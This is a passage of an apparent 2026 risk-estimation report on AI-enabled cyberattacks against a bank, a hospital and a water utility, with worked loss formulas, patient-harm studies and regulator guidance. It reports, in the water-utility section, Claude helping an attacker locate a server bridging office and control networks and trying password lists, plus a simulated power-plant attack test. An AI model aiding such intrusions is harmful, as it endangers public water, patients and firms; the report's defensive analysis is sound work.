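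A second kind of dependence is harder to deal with. If AI turns out to be better at hacking than the head of security expects, the values for attempts and for all five stages will probably all be near the top of their ranges. The simulation drew each input separately, so a high value for one was often paired with a low value for another. SaferAI also treats its inputs as independent and lists this as a limitation.

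Giving the attempts and the stages a moderate correlation of 0.5 with one another, again on a logarithmic scale, raises the average loss from $2.2 million to $4.2 million and the top of the 90% range from $7.7 million to $16 million. Nobody knows the right correlation, so the bank should run the simulation with and without it and treat the $2.2 million average as the result of an optimistic assumption.

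### Thin data

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on hacking can draw on decades of breach reports and lists of software flaws, while experts on biological attacks have to reason about events that have never happened. But even the hacking records omit much of what a risk model needs, especially failed attacks.

SaferAI's baseline shows how much guesswork this can involve. Murray and colleagues arrived at ten ransomware groups by starting from about 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with a ransomware maker's software. They assumed that 200 were groups of the right size, that 40% of those attacked small firms, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the remainder broke in through software flaws. Their range was 1 to 40 groups.

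The figure of 200 attempts a year is even less well supported. One of the estimates behind it, 350, came from records of about three or four successful attacks per affiliate each year. Murray and colleagues divided this by an assumed success rate of 10%, then multiplied by ten for the members of a group, which treats each affiliate in the records as one person. If those affiliates were groups, the estimate would be about 35.

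The bank has better data on the early stages. Suppose its records for 2021–23 contain 30 attempts, six of which gained a foothold. The baseline's 10 attempts a year and 0.2 chance of a foothold come from these records, and the 95% confidence interval for that chance is 8% to 39%. No attacker got far enough to reveal much about the later stages, but the bank can pay a security company to attack its network from a foothold and see where its defenses fail.

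The bank can ask a chatbot for the missing numbers, but until someone has compared such estimates with real outcomes, it should use them only to find considerations that its staff overlooked. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop, describes concern that using chatbots to estimate risk is new and lacks evidence, but also a strong desire to test it, because few people understand both AI and a particular area of risk.

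The formula also assumes that the bank's defenses do not change. SaferAI thinks this is probably the biggest drawback of its models, since companies that lose money to attackers will spend more on protection. The bank's estimate is therefore out of date as soon as an important defense improves or fails.

### Losses shared across firms

An attack on another company can harm a bank. If criminals disable a payment processor that 50 banks use, all 50 lose business at once, and they compete for the same few companies that help with recovery. The formula leaves this out because it counts only attempts against the example bank and assumes a normal cost for each breach.

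Worms, malicious programs that spread without human help, could do even more widespread damage. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the powerful exploits such worms need, the additional damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. But those attackers may never get that capability, and the bank can't work out its own share from a worldwide total.

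The head of security can treat a shared failure as a separate scenario. If it has a 2% chance of happening in a year and would cost the bank $20 million, it adds $0.4 million to the expected annual loss. The bank should leave these events out of its count of direct attempts, or it will count them twice.

This correction covers only the bank's own losses. Aldasoro and colleagues are concerned with the whole financial system, where many moderate losses on the same day can be worse than the same losses spread over a year. Regulators have to estimate that risk, because no single bank can see enough of the system.

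### Impersonation fraud

Criminals can also use AI to impersonate people. They can copy an executive's voice, appear as a colleague on a video call, or write a convincing email claiming that a supplier's bank details have changed. Few tests measure how well models do this. Among SaferAI's scenarios, late-2025 AI raised the risk most for phishing by amateurs. Even there, SaferAI had to use its two hacking benchmarks, although neither tests the ability to deceive people.

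Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which an automated system researched its targets and wrote phishing emails to them. Fifty-four percent of recipients clicked on a link, about the same as for emails by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing emails. The bank should not multiply its fraud losses by 4.5 (54 ÷ 12), because a click does not necessarily lead to a payment. For example, a second employee may have to approve a transfer. Criminals have also used AI to write emails since at least 2023, so recent losses already include some of its effect.

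National figures can also mislead. The FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2024, with reported losses of just over $70 million, or about $360 per complaint. But the FBI counts fraud through companies' email accounts separately, so the average is a poor guide to what a false invoice would cost a bank. An industry group counted about four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020. Criminals lacked good AI tools for much of that period, so AI can't explain the whole increase.

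The bank's own loss records are therefore the best starting point. Suppose staff made three payments to impostors in 2024, four in 2025 and six in 2026, with an average loss of $150,000 after recoveries. Six cases a year would cost $0.9 million. The 95% confidence interval for a count of six is about 2 to 13, so the expected annual loss could be from $0.3 million to $2 million even if nothing changed.

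The doubling between 2024 and 2026 is weak evidence of a trend. If each of the nine cases in those two years had been equally likely to fall in either year, at least six would have been in 2026 about a quarter of the time. The bank can see a trend more clearly in the attempts that staff noticed and stopped, because there are many more of them. It should record whether each attempt used a cloned voice, a video or only text, and which check stopped it.

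Past losses may also miss a rare, very large fraud. If one case in 20 cost $3 million and the rest cost $150,000, the average loss per case would almost double. Yet the bank would have had about an even chance of seeing no such case among its 13. The head of security can estimate an upper limit on the loss from a single case by asking how much one deceived employee could send without anyone else's approval.

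## What changes for a hospital or a utility

A hospital or a water company faces the same AI models as the example bank, so it can reuse the bank's claim records, its dates for when criminals will have a capability, and its formula for the expected yearly loss. The inputs to the formula change because an attack can injure people as well as cost money, and because much of the equipment is old and hard to update. The attackers may also differ. Criminals usually attack hospitals for ransom, but a group that attacks a water system may work for a hostile state and not want money.

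### What ransomware does to patients

The best evidence on how attacks affect patients comes from a study of ransomware, which locks an organization's systems until it pays. In *Hacked to Pieces*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay linked 74 attacks on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to claims from Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. They compared each attacked hospital with others in the same state, before and during the attack, but left out the nearest hospitals, which often take in patients the attacked hospital turns away.

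In the first week of an attack, the number of patients fell by 17% to 25%, depending on the type of care. Ambulances brought 26% fewer people to the emergency room, and outpatient revenue from imaging fell by 44%. Patient numbers recovered within three weeks.

Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, the share who died there rose by 0.77 percentage points from about 3.7%, a relative increase of 21%. This increase narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When McGlave and colleagues instead compared the attacked hospitals with ones that criminals attacked later, the rise was 1.2 points, or 36%. In the 31 attacks that led hospitals to divert ambulances or delay scheduled care, the rise was between 1.3 and 1.9 points. Among Black patients, it was more than 2 points.

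The version that Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) published in an economics journal gives a higher headline figure, a 34% to 38% increase in deaths, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Paubox, a company that sells email security to healthcare organizations, says this figure comes from the comparison with hospitals attacked later. In the working paper, the researchers had called that comparison less suitable because most of the attacks happened in the last two years of the study. A hospital should therefore plan with a range that starts at about 20%.

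Even that may overstate the number of lives lost. McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving the hospital, so some patients who died in the hospital might otherwise have died soon afterwards.

Attacks also vary a great deal. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that total admissions at infected hospitals fell by only about 6% a day when the WannaCry ransomware spread through Britain's National Health Service in 2017.

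Average death rates don't show a hospital which patients are at particular risk from a cyberattack. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries and searched Reddit for accounts by patients and staff. It identified two such groups: people for whom minutes or hours matter, such as those with a stroke or major trauma, and people who depend on digital systems and can deteriorate quickly, including patients with cancer or diabetes.

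The review lists 316 harms, but 184 of them come from Reddit posts, and the total doesn't measure how often harm occurs. The review is more useful as a checklist. It links failed radiotherapy machines to harm in cancer patients, and failed monitoring to fetal deaths. It also includes door-access failures that kept staff from giving life-saving treatment, a risk few security teams would think of.

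### Old medical devices

A hospital can update an office laptop overnight, but updating a scanner may mean canceling appointments and waiting for the manufacturer to approve the change. Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing body, expects that hospitals will need plans for taking devices offline to patch them. It considers old systems and outside suppliers the biggest risks.

AI shortens the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks that use it. If that time falls from 30 days to one, a laptop that a hospital patches after 14 days goes from being safe to being exposed for 13 days. A scanner that the hospital patches after 180 days goes from being exposed for 150 days to being exposed for 179, about a fifth longer. The scanner is still the easier target, but faster attacks make a bigger difference to the laptop. A hospital that blames AI for all the risk from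 its old devices would overestimate the threat from AI, because it already had much of that risk.

The number of connected devices also matters. In an American Hospital Association (AHA) briefing for hospital trustees, Alabdulkarim (2026) points out that AI is becoming part of health records, imaging systems and networked devices, which gives attackers more targets.

### A worked example for a hospital

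The example hospital, like the bank, is invented. It has 200 patients on a typical day, and half of them are similar to the older patients in the Medicare study.

The hospital's head of security doesn't need to build the baseline from stages, because McGlave and colleagues have counted the attacks. About 4% of US hospitals were attacked in the six years to 2021, or roughly 0.7% a year. That rate suits a baseline because the period ended before criminals made much use of AI. But attacks on healthcare providers more than doubled during those years, and some never became public, so the head of security starts at 2% a year.

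The bank estimated that AI-equipped attackers would cause 3.75 times as many breaches. The hospital accepts the bank's reasoning and multiplies that figure by 1.2 to account for its old devices, which gives 4.5. The cost of $6 million per attack includes $1.5 million in lost revenue, McGlave and colleagues' estimate for an average hospital. The rest is an invented allowance for recovery and legal claims.

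| | Baseline | AI-equipped attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware attacks per year | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Cost per attack | $6 million | $6 million |
| Expected yearly cost | $0.12 million | $0.54 million |
| Extra deaths per attack among 100 older inpatients | 0.8–1.2 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Expected extra deaths per year | about 0.02 | 0.07–0.11 |

The hospital's financial risk is a quarter of the bank's $2.16 million, but the hospital should also expect about one extra death every 9 to 14 years. A board that saw only the dollar figure would not know about the expected deaths. The head of security reports the two figures separately, because converting deaths into dollars would hide a moral judgment in the calculation.

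The estimate leaves out the 100 younger patients, because the study did not cover them. It also leaves out people who arrive after the attack starts. McGlave and colleagues found a smaller rise in deaths among these later patients, about half a percentage point, but that result is harder to interpret because a hospital under attack may admit different patients than usual.

The death figures also depend on other hospitals being able to help. McGlave and colleagues found that neighboring hospitals absorbed most of the displaced patients without a detectable rise in deaths, though the extra patients strained them. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, which examined 19,857 visits, found crowding and longer waits near an attacked health system. In Health-ISAC's *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber*, security chief Errol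 Weiss worries about "rapid, coordinated outages" across a large area. If AI let a gang attack every hospital in a city in the same week, ambulances would have nowhere to go, and the death figures would be too low.

### Suppliers that many hospitals share

Criminals can also disrupt a hospital without attacking its network. In February 2024 they disabled Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth company that processes insurance claims and payments for much of the US health system. Hospitals and pharmacies struggled to get paid, even if they had been careful with their own security. That June, the US Department of Homeland Security warned that an attack on "a major health insurer" had revealed an unknown or underappreciated "concentration of risks" (quoted in Health-ISAC, 2024).

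An attack the same year on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, did more direct harm. Straw and colleagues cite reports of one confirmed death and 170 cases of harm to patients from canceled transfusions and operations.

Suppose the example hospital needs five outside suppliers to treat patients normally, and each has a 3% chance of a serious outage in a year. If the outages are independent, the chance of at least one is 14% (1 − 0.97^5), which is higher than the chance of an attack on the hospital itself. The hospital should estimate this risk separately, as the bank did for its payment processor, and work out how long hospital staff could manage without each supplier.

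### Guidance for hospitals in 2026

Some of the 2026 guidance is more useful for this estimate than the rest. In May, Health-ISAC's *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026) projected that tools like Mythos would spread around the world by late 2026. The forecast was good, since open-weight models reached that level between August and November. The same bulletin also describes Mythos as letting non-experts carry out complex attacks independently, but test scores alone can't support that claim about uplift.

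According to Periop Leader (2026), the American Hospital Association (AHA) called the Five Eyes statement of June "a clear and stark warning" and likewise spoke of "months, not years". This endorsement adds little evidence, because the AHA was responding to the agencies. The AHA's *Top 3 Healthcare Cyber Threats in 2026* is more useful for setting priorities, because it lists AI alongside geopolitical attacks and suppliers, and all three can be part of the same attack.

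The US health department has proposed requiring encryption, multifactor authentication and network segmentation. Paubox reports that the department has delayed the change and now aims for July 2027. The example hospital should therefore not assume that its suppliers will have these protections during most of the next 12 months.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cybersecurity Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) covers the AI that hospitals use themselves, including the risk that someone corrupts its training data. It doesn't help hospitals estimate what attackers can do. The Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit that sets standards, plans to publish a tool for that by the end of 2026, according to Healthcare Dive.

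### What to do with a biological-risk rating

Developers also rate some models for biological risk, broadly the danger that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A hospital has no way to turn this rating of a model's capability into the probability of an attack in its city, though it may worry about the rating more than any hacking score because it would have to treat the victims. Test scores can also overstate how much a model helps people, as the trial with laboratory novices suggested.

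Suppose the example hospital puts the yearly chance of a serious natural outbreak at 2% and of a deliberate one at 0.01%. If it tripled the second figure because of a new rating, the total would rise from 2.01% to 2.03%. The hospital needs protective equipment, isolation rooms and a way to report unusual cases for either kind of outbreak, so the rating hardly changes the argument for them.

This calculation may understate severity, because someone could design a deliberate outbreak to be worse than a natural one. The hospital could therefore reasonably respond to a higher rating by rehearsing its outbreak plan and asking the public health authority whether its advice has changed. It should not use the rating in its hacking estimate.

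### From office computers to pumps and valves

A water company's pumps and valves run on programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers. An attacker can steal customer records from the office network without affecting the water supply. To interrupt the supply, the attacker has to get from the office network into the control systems, or find a controller connected directly to the internet.

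There is one well-documented attempt to cross from an office network to industrial equipment with the help of AI. During the campaign against Mexican government agencies, the attacker also broke into the office network of the water utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how Claude found a server that connected the office to the industrial equipment and identified it as important. The attacker had not asked about control systems and showed no real knowledge of them. Claude then tried a long list of likely passwords, but none worked, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker got any further.

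Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so the bank's rule about interests applies to its advice that prevention alone is no longer enough. Its other main finding was that the AI models then available gave attackers no new abilities against control systems and mainly made those systems easier to notice. This finding deserves more weight because it runs against the company's interest, but it dates from May 2026, before the strongest models of the autumn came out.

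WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, inferred that utilities now have less time between a break-in and an attempted attack on their equipment, and that more attackers can attempt one (Snow, 2026, *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*). Both inferences are plausible, but both rest on the same single case.

Attackers have done far more damage by attacking equipment directly. In July 2026 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported attacks on water utilities in at least seven states. According to their alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the attackers reached controllers over the internet and changed their addresses and passwords, so that staff could no longer monitor or operate the equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure or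 had flooding. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, reported boil-water notices. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, reports that investigators suspected groups linked to Iran. Neither government alert mentions AI, which the attackers would hardly have needed to change settings on controllers they could reach over the internet.

CISA later counted more than 100 targets in July. These are utilities in the headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) but internet-exposed systems in the article, and one utility can have several such systems. CISA also said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, which is hard to reconcile with the boil-water notices unless "significant" means something worse. A water company should record what happened to the water, whether or not the disruption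 is called significant.

### What a simulated power plant can tell a water company

Few evaluations test attacks on control systems. The best-known is AISI's Cooling Tower, which simulates a power plant. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The result shows that a general-purpose model can attack industrial equipment without a human specialist directing it. A water company should no longer count on attackers being ignorant of its equipment.

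The 30% comes from a simulation and is not the chance that a model could cut off a town's water. The simulation had no operators to notice a strange reading and send someone to the site. A water company also uses different controllers, often from several decades and manufacturers. The physical process gives defenders time that a simulation may not reproduce. If the storage tanks are full, for example, a pump can stop for an hour without anyone losing water.

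SaferAI's two scenarios, sabotage of a smaller power utility and of a large one, cover some of what the simulation leaves out. Murray and colleagues use such pairs to study "target uplift", or how much AI helps attackers take on bigger and better-defended victims. In both scenarios, their simulated experts' estimates of expected damage were higher with AI than without it.

A water company can use the stages from the scenario for the smaller utility. It needs to add a second scenario for less skilled attackers who find an exposed controller, because July's attackers did not behave like an elite unit. It also needs to account for harm to the public, since Murray and colleagues measure damage in money.

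### A worked example for a water company

The example water company supplies 100,000 people. Its head of security estimates how often an attacker who starts in the office network would interrupt the supply.

| | Baseline | AI-equipped attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts on the office network per year | 5 | 10 |
| 1. Take over the office network | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 2. Cross to the control systems | 0.10 | 0.15 |
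| 3. Make a damaging change | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 4. Cause an interruption before staff take manual control | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Interruptions per year | 0.001 | 0.0072 |

The Monterrey case is the reason for raising the figure for the second stage, but only by half, because the attempt failed. Cooling Tower is the reason for raising the figure for the third. With these figures, AI increases the risk of an interruption about sevenfold, from one in 1,000 years to one in about 140 years.

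The company then discovers that a cellular modem, fitted by a contractor years ago, connects one controller to the internet. CISA warned that even well-run utilities have such modems, and that routine scans may miss them. The head of security estimates a 10% yearly chance that someone attacks the controller, an 80% chance that the attack works and a 20% chance that staff don't take over in time. Multiplying these gives 0.016 interruptions a year, more than twice the risk from the office route with AI included.

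If each interruption left everyone without safe water for three days, the two routes together would cause an average loss of about 7,000 person-days of safe water a year (0.0232 × 300,000). Removing the modem would cut that to about 2,200, a reduction the company would not get by spending the same week studying the latest system card.

### Manual operation and the age of the equipment

The fourth stage depends on whether staff can keep operating by hand. A worker at a pumping station can often turn a valve, but nobody at a bank can process the day's transfers by hand if criminals take over its payments system. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* reports that staff in one Minnesota city restored a plant within 90 minutes, while the city had two days' water in its tower, and that another city in the state switched to manual operation.

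Falling back on manual operation works only if enough people know how to do it. Suppose the example company has 40 pumping stations, and a crew needs three hours to reach each one and switch it over. Five crews would finish in 24 hours, comfortably within the two days that the storage tanks last. If recent retirements have left only two trained crews, they would need 60 hours, and some taps would run dry. The 20% in the table would then be much too low for an attack on every station at once. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practice manual operation routinely. Timing a drill would give the company a better estimate than any published source.

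Manual operation is also tiring and expensive to keep up. CISA said some utilities ran by hand for a sustained period after the July attacks, so the estimate should include the cost of staffing sites around the clock.

Controllers can stay in service long after the manufacturer stops fixing their flaws. The FBI and EPA recommend listing every device that will lose support in the next 12 months and replacing or isolating each one. The NCSC says "tech on the cheap" has left British organizations open to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses.

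The bank can revise its estimate every year and change its software to match. A water company that installs a controller today may still depend on it in 2041, and nobody knows what attackers' models will be able to do by then. The company's head of security can use the 12-month estimate to decide how to protect existing controllers, but should choose new ones assuming that attackers will eventually find flaws in them.

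### Statements from the water and electricity authorities

Water authorities' statements about AI in 2026 were mostly measured. In April, WaterISAC's *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) described the model as speeding up familiar threats and warned of a "notable risk" to sectors that rely on old control systems. But the bulletin overstates its evidence when it says the time between finding a flaw and using it has fallen to hours. The experts it cites put it at "hours or days", a difference that matters to a company that installs updates weekly.

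In June, WaterISAC's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) told utilities they didn't need to treat the new model as "a standalone emergency". The July attacks used exposed controllers, which is consistent with that advice.

The EPA's warnings that spring concerned Iran more than AI. In March the agency noted that earlier attacks had forced some utilities to operate by hand for a time. In April it and three other agencies warned that attacks by Iranian-affiliated groups were under way (EPA 2026). These warnings should raise a water company's estimate of attempted attacks, because they describe who is attacking and what they target.

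The EPA has also warned that utilities could create a risk by sharing their data with AI service providers. One provider asked a utility for all of its control-system logs for 2026. The EPA agreed with WaterISAC and the American Water Works Association that such data, pooled across many utilities, could reveal weaknesses. A company that hires someone to estimate its risk should therefore ask where its data will go.

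Electric utilities get security information mainly through the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), run by NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of North America's grid. E-ISAC shares this information with over 1,900 members and partners, according to Michael Ball's testimony to Congress (Ball, 2025). A power company can ask E-ISAC how often intruders in office networks have reached control systems, which is the number it most needs for its estimate. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses models such as Mythos to find flaws and tell defenders which to fix first, according to S&P Global (2026). Gold Eagle will help most where a utility can install the fix.

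### The three sectors compared

| Sector | Main loss | Slowest defense | Best evidence source | Largest gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Money, through recovery costs, lost business and fraud | Replacing old core systems, such as the example bank's payments system from 2009 | Its own records of attempts and losses | How often AI-equipped attackers get past staff who are watching the network |
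| Hospital | Delayed care and deaths, as well as money | Patching medical devices without interrupting treatment | The Medicare study by McGlave and colleagues | Harm to younger patients, and harm when several hospitals fail at once |
| Water or power utility | Interrupted or unsafe supply | Replacing controllers that the manufacturer no longer supports | Government incident alerts, and the company's own manual drills | How often attackers cross from the office network to the control systems |

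## Acting on the estimate and correcting it

A director of the example bank might think that the head of security has wasted several weeks on the estimate, because regulators from Canada to South Africa recommend much the same protective measures and the bank should simply take them.

### Why not just follow the advice?

Crisanto and colleagues support that view. They reviewed the responses of financial authorities in eleven jurisdictions and concluded that frontier AI leaves the foundations of security unchanged and mainly requires firms to carry out existing practices faster and more intensively. In May 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Bank of England and Treasury said that their joint statement on frontier AI was not meant to introduce new expectations. Similarly, fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* found nothing new in the NCSC's December advice except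 a call for more speed.

Many organizations are also behind on basic security work. Crisanto and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. O'Keefe, Simonis and Inzitari note that the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) told firms in May not to "wait for perfect clarity".

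The director is right about any measure that would pay for itself even against attackers without AI, and the bank should take those measures now. But the regulators' advice leaves a lot for each bank to decide.

| Authority | What it recommends | What the bank still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| UK authorities | Fix flaws faster while limiting the operational risks of doing so | How much downtime to accept |
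| European Central Bank | Use existing AI tools to look for flaws, even minor ones | How many minor flaws to fix |
| BaFin (Germany) | Speed up patching | Which systems to patch first |
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority | Review defenses on the assumption that attacks come at machine speed, and strengthen recovery | How to divide money between prevention and recovery |
| Bank of Spain | Improve quality control of new software and respond to flaws faster | When to cut testing short |
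| APRA and ASIC (Australia) | Settle decisions about shutdown and recovery before an incident | What would justify a shutdown |

Some authorities want firms to consider the threat when making these choices. The British statement says spending should reflect it. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), in which British authorities and financial firms work together, wants firms to decide how much disruption they will accept in return for rapid fixes, according to FIN's *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026). APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), which followed nine meetings with more than 380 organizations, lists as one sign of a prepared firm evidence that frontier AI has influenced its investment or other decisions. A bank needs at least a rough estimate of the threat to make such decisions sensibly.

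### The break-even probability

Suppose a supplier offers the bank stronger email filtering and login protection for $0.6 million a year. The head of security expects this to halve attackers' chance of getting a foothold, which would also halve the expected loss. The expected loss would fall by $0.29 million a year in the baseline and by $1.08 million a year against AI-equipped attackers, so the purchase pays for itself only in the second case.

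If p is the probability of facing AI-equipped attackers, the bank should buy when:

0.29 × (1 − p) + 1.08 × p > 0.6

This is true when p is above about 39%.

To estimate p, the head of security multiplies the probability that the strongest models would usually beat a network like the bank's by the probability that criminals will have such a model within a year. The second probability is 80%, and the first depends on which evidence the bank counts.

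| Evidence counted | Probability of AI-equipped attackers | Average yearly saving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | 40% × 80% = 32% | $0.54 million | Do not buy |
| AISI's test, with both advisories wrongly counted as fresh evidence | 86% × 80% = 69% | $0.83 million | Buy, by mistake |
| AISI's test and an independent field report | 66.7% × 80% = 53% | $0.71 million | Buy |

Double counting would therefore lead the bank to make a purchase its evidence doesn't justify. The same purchase would be justified if investigators published the field report.

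The mistake would cost only about $60,000 a year, because 32% is close to the break-even point. If the supplier charged $0.8 million for the same protection, the break-even point would be 65%. Double counting would still lead the bank to buy it, but the mistake would then cost about $260,000 a year.

The decision not to buy at 32% is close, because the calculation treats attackers as either fully AI-equipped or no better than in 2021–23. Criminals could use AI to write better emails even if it couldn't beat the bank's staff. If better emails alone raised their chance of a foothold from 0.2 to 0.3, the average saving would be about $0.61 million, almost exactly the price. But criminals may not have the capability until partway through the year, which would reduce the first year's saving.

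### What more evidence is worth

With a decision this close, the bank might do better to pay for more evidence first. The value of information is how much better off the bank expects to be if it sees the evidence before deciding.

Suppose a security company offers to attack a realistic copy of the bank's network with a strong model while the bank's staff defend it. The head of security thinks the attack has a 90% chance of succeeding if models can usually beat such a network, and a 30% chance if they can't. Given a 40% chance that they can, the overall chance of success is 54% (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3).

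After a successful attack, the probability that models can beat the bank would rise from 40% to 67%. The bank would then buy the protection and gain about $110,000 a year on average. After a failed attack, it would not buy the protection, just as it wouldn't without the test. The attack has a 54% chance of succeeding, so the test is worth about $60,000 (0.54 × $110,000) for a one-year decision. It would be worth more if the result stayed useful for longer, but models are improving too quickly to count on that.

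Evidence is useful for a decision only if it could change that decision. The bank would buy only if the 40% estimate rose to at least 49%, which would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. The NCSC's December advisory had a ratio of 1.2, so it could not have changed the bank's decision.

As the simulation suggested, the bank may learn more by estimating the cost of a breach more precisely. The break-even of 39% is based on a cost of $8 million. At $12 million it would fall to 14%, and at $5 million it would rise to 85%. Either cost would make the decision much clearer.

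### Choices that hold up across the range

Some measures are worth taking whichever kind of attacker the bank faces. The table compares the protection with two other invented options.

| Option | Yearly cost | Net gain in the baseline | Net gain against AI-equipped attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearse restoring systems from backups, which cuts the cost of a breach by a quarter | $0.1 million | $0.04 million | $0.44 million |
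| Buy email and login protection, which halves the chance of a foothold | $0.6 million | −$0.31 million | $0.48 million |
| Hire a larger monitoring team, which cuts the chance of serious harm at the last stage by two-thirds | $1.5 million | −$1.12 million | −$0.06 million |

The bank can start the rehearsals without settling any argument about AI. It should turn down the larger team at this price, since the bank would lose money on it whether or not attackers are equipped with AI. Only the decision about email and login protection depends on the probability of AI-equipped attackers.

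An organization can't add together the gains from different measures. Once rehearsals have cut the cost of a breach to $6 million, the email and login protection would prevent less damage, so its break-even probability rises from 39% to 65%. The field report raises the probability only to 53%, which would no longer justify the protection. The bank should therefore take the cheap measure first and then recalculate.

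Average losses also don't show how severe a rare disaster could be. Against AI-equipped attackers, the protection would roughly halve the 2.7% yearly chance of losing more than $20 million. If such a loss could ruin the bank, the directors might reasonably buy the protection at 32%, as people buy fire insurance that costs more than their expected loss.

Waiting for better evidence can be risky too. Criminals could have GPT-6 Astra's capability as early as January 2027, and a control that takes six months to install would already be late. ASIC's advice not to wait makes most sense for slow projects. The bank could negotiate a contract it can cancel, or do the preparatory work while it waits for evidence.

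### Patching too fast and too slowly

The bank can also do harm by overreacting. In November 2026, the US National Security Agency's (NSA) internal network was disrupted for three days. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as saying that some systems had failed to come back up as expected after patching. The patches were for PHP, a common programming language. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* gives the same explanation, citing Clayton and several other sources.

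Clayton blamed the patching but did not say that the NSA had rushed it. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that it was also unclear whether AI had found the flaw.

Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration had outages at around the same time. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) said that the causes remained unclear. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the US government saw no sign that the outages were linked or that hackers had caused them. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026), published the same day as the Straits Times article, reported that officials and members of Congress increasingly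 saw the rush to patch as a contributing factor, but the evidence was weaker than its headline suggests.

Slow patching is dangerous too. In October the internet company Cloudflare reported millions of attempts to exploit PHP (DiMolfetta, 2026, *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes*). Most such attempts probably fail, but a company that put off patching PHP to avoid an outage would have stayed exposed to them.

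The bank can compare the two dangers for each patch. Suppose a patch to the payments system has a 3% chance of causing a $1 million outage if staff install it at once, and a 0.5% chance if they test it for three days first. Testing reduces the expected cost of an outage by $25,000. During those three days, attackers could use the flaw to cause an $8 million breach. The two dangers are equal when the daily chance of that is:

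$25,000 ÷ (3 × $8 million) ≈ 0.1%

If attackers are already exploiting the flaw and can reach the system from the internet, the daily chance might be 0.5%, and the bank should patch at once. If the system is deep inside the network and nobody is known to be exploiting the flaw, the chance might be 0.01%, and the bank should test first. A hospital would have to weigh money and also the delays in treatment that either an attack or an untested patch could cause.

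Most flaws don't need emergency treatment. The security company VulnCheck, cited in The Straits Times, counted 100,000 flaws made public in 2026, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. If the bank's software had 500 of those flaws and they were typical, attackers would have exploited about seven of them somewhere in the world. The true number is probably higher, because some attacks go unnoticed and attackers prefer widely used software. But treating all 500 as emergencies would add a lot of outage risk for little protection.

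In September, firms told the FCA that severity ratings alone were becoming a poor guide to what to fix first, because AI models can combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. The FCA suggests considering how easily attackers could exploit a flaw, what protects the system, and which important services depend on it. AICD, Australia's institute of company directors, summarizes advice to the country's boards to install patches automatically where the effect on operations would be small. Where a bank can't patch quickly, CMORG recommends other protection in the meantime, such as cutting the system off from the internet.

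Directors should decide in advance how much planned downtime they will accept, so that staff don't have to argue for it during an emergency. Crisanto and colleagues cite the Institute of International Finance, a trade association, which wants people to see planned downtime as responsible practice instead of failure. Banks would benefit from that change, but the argument is sound, since an hour of planned downtime on a Sunday night is better than a day's outage during the week. Banks also need to coordinate. *Frontier and agentic AI*, from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, warns that defensive actions that protect individual firms can together make disruption worse. If 50 banks disconnected from the same payment processor at once, customers would suffer much as they would in an attack.

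### When to estimate again

The bank should recalculate the estimate every quarter, and sooner if something important changes. APRA expects boards to have monitoring with clear triggers, according to the law firm Corrs. Writing the triggers down in advance helps the bank avoid both reacting to every headline and explaining away bad news.

| Trigger | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model completes Zero Energy or an equally hard range | When criminals will have the capability |
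| Investigators report that an AI agent took over a monitored network like the bank's | Whether models can beat the bank's defenses |
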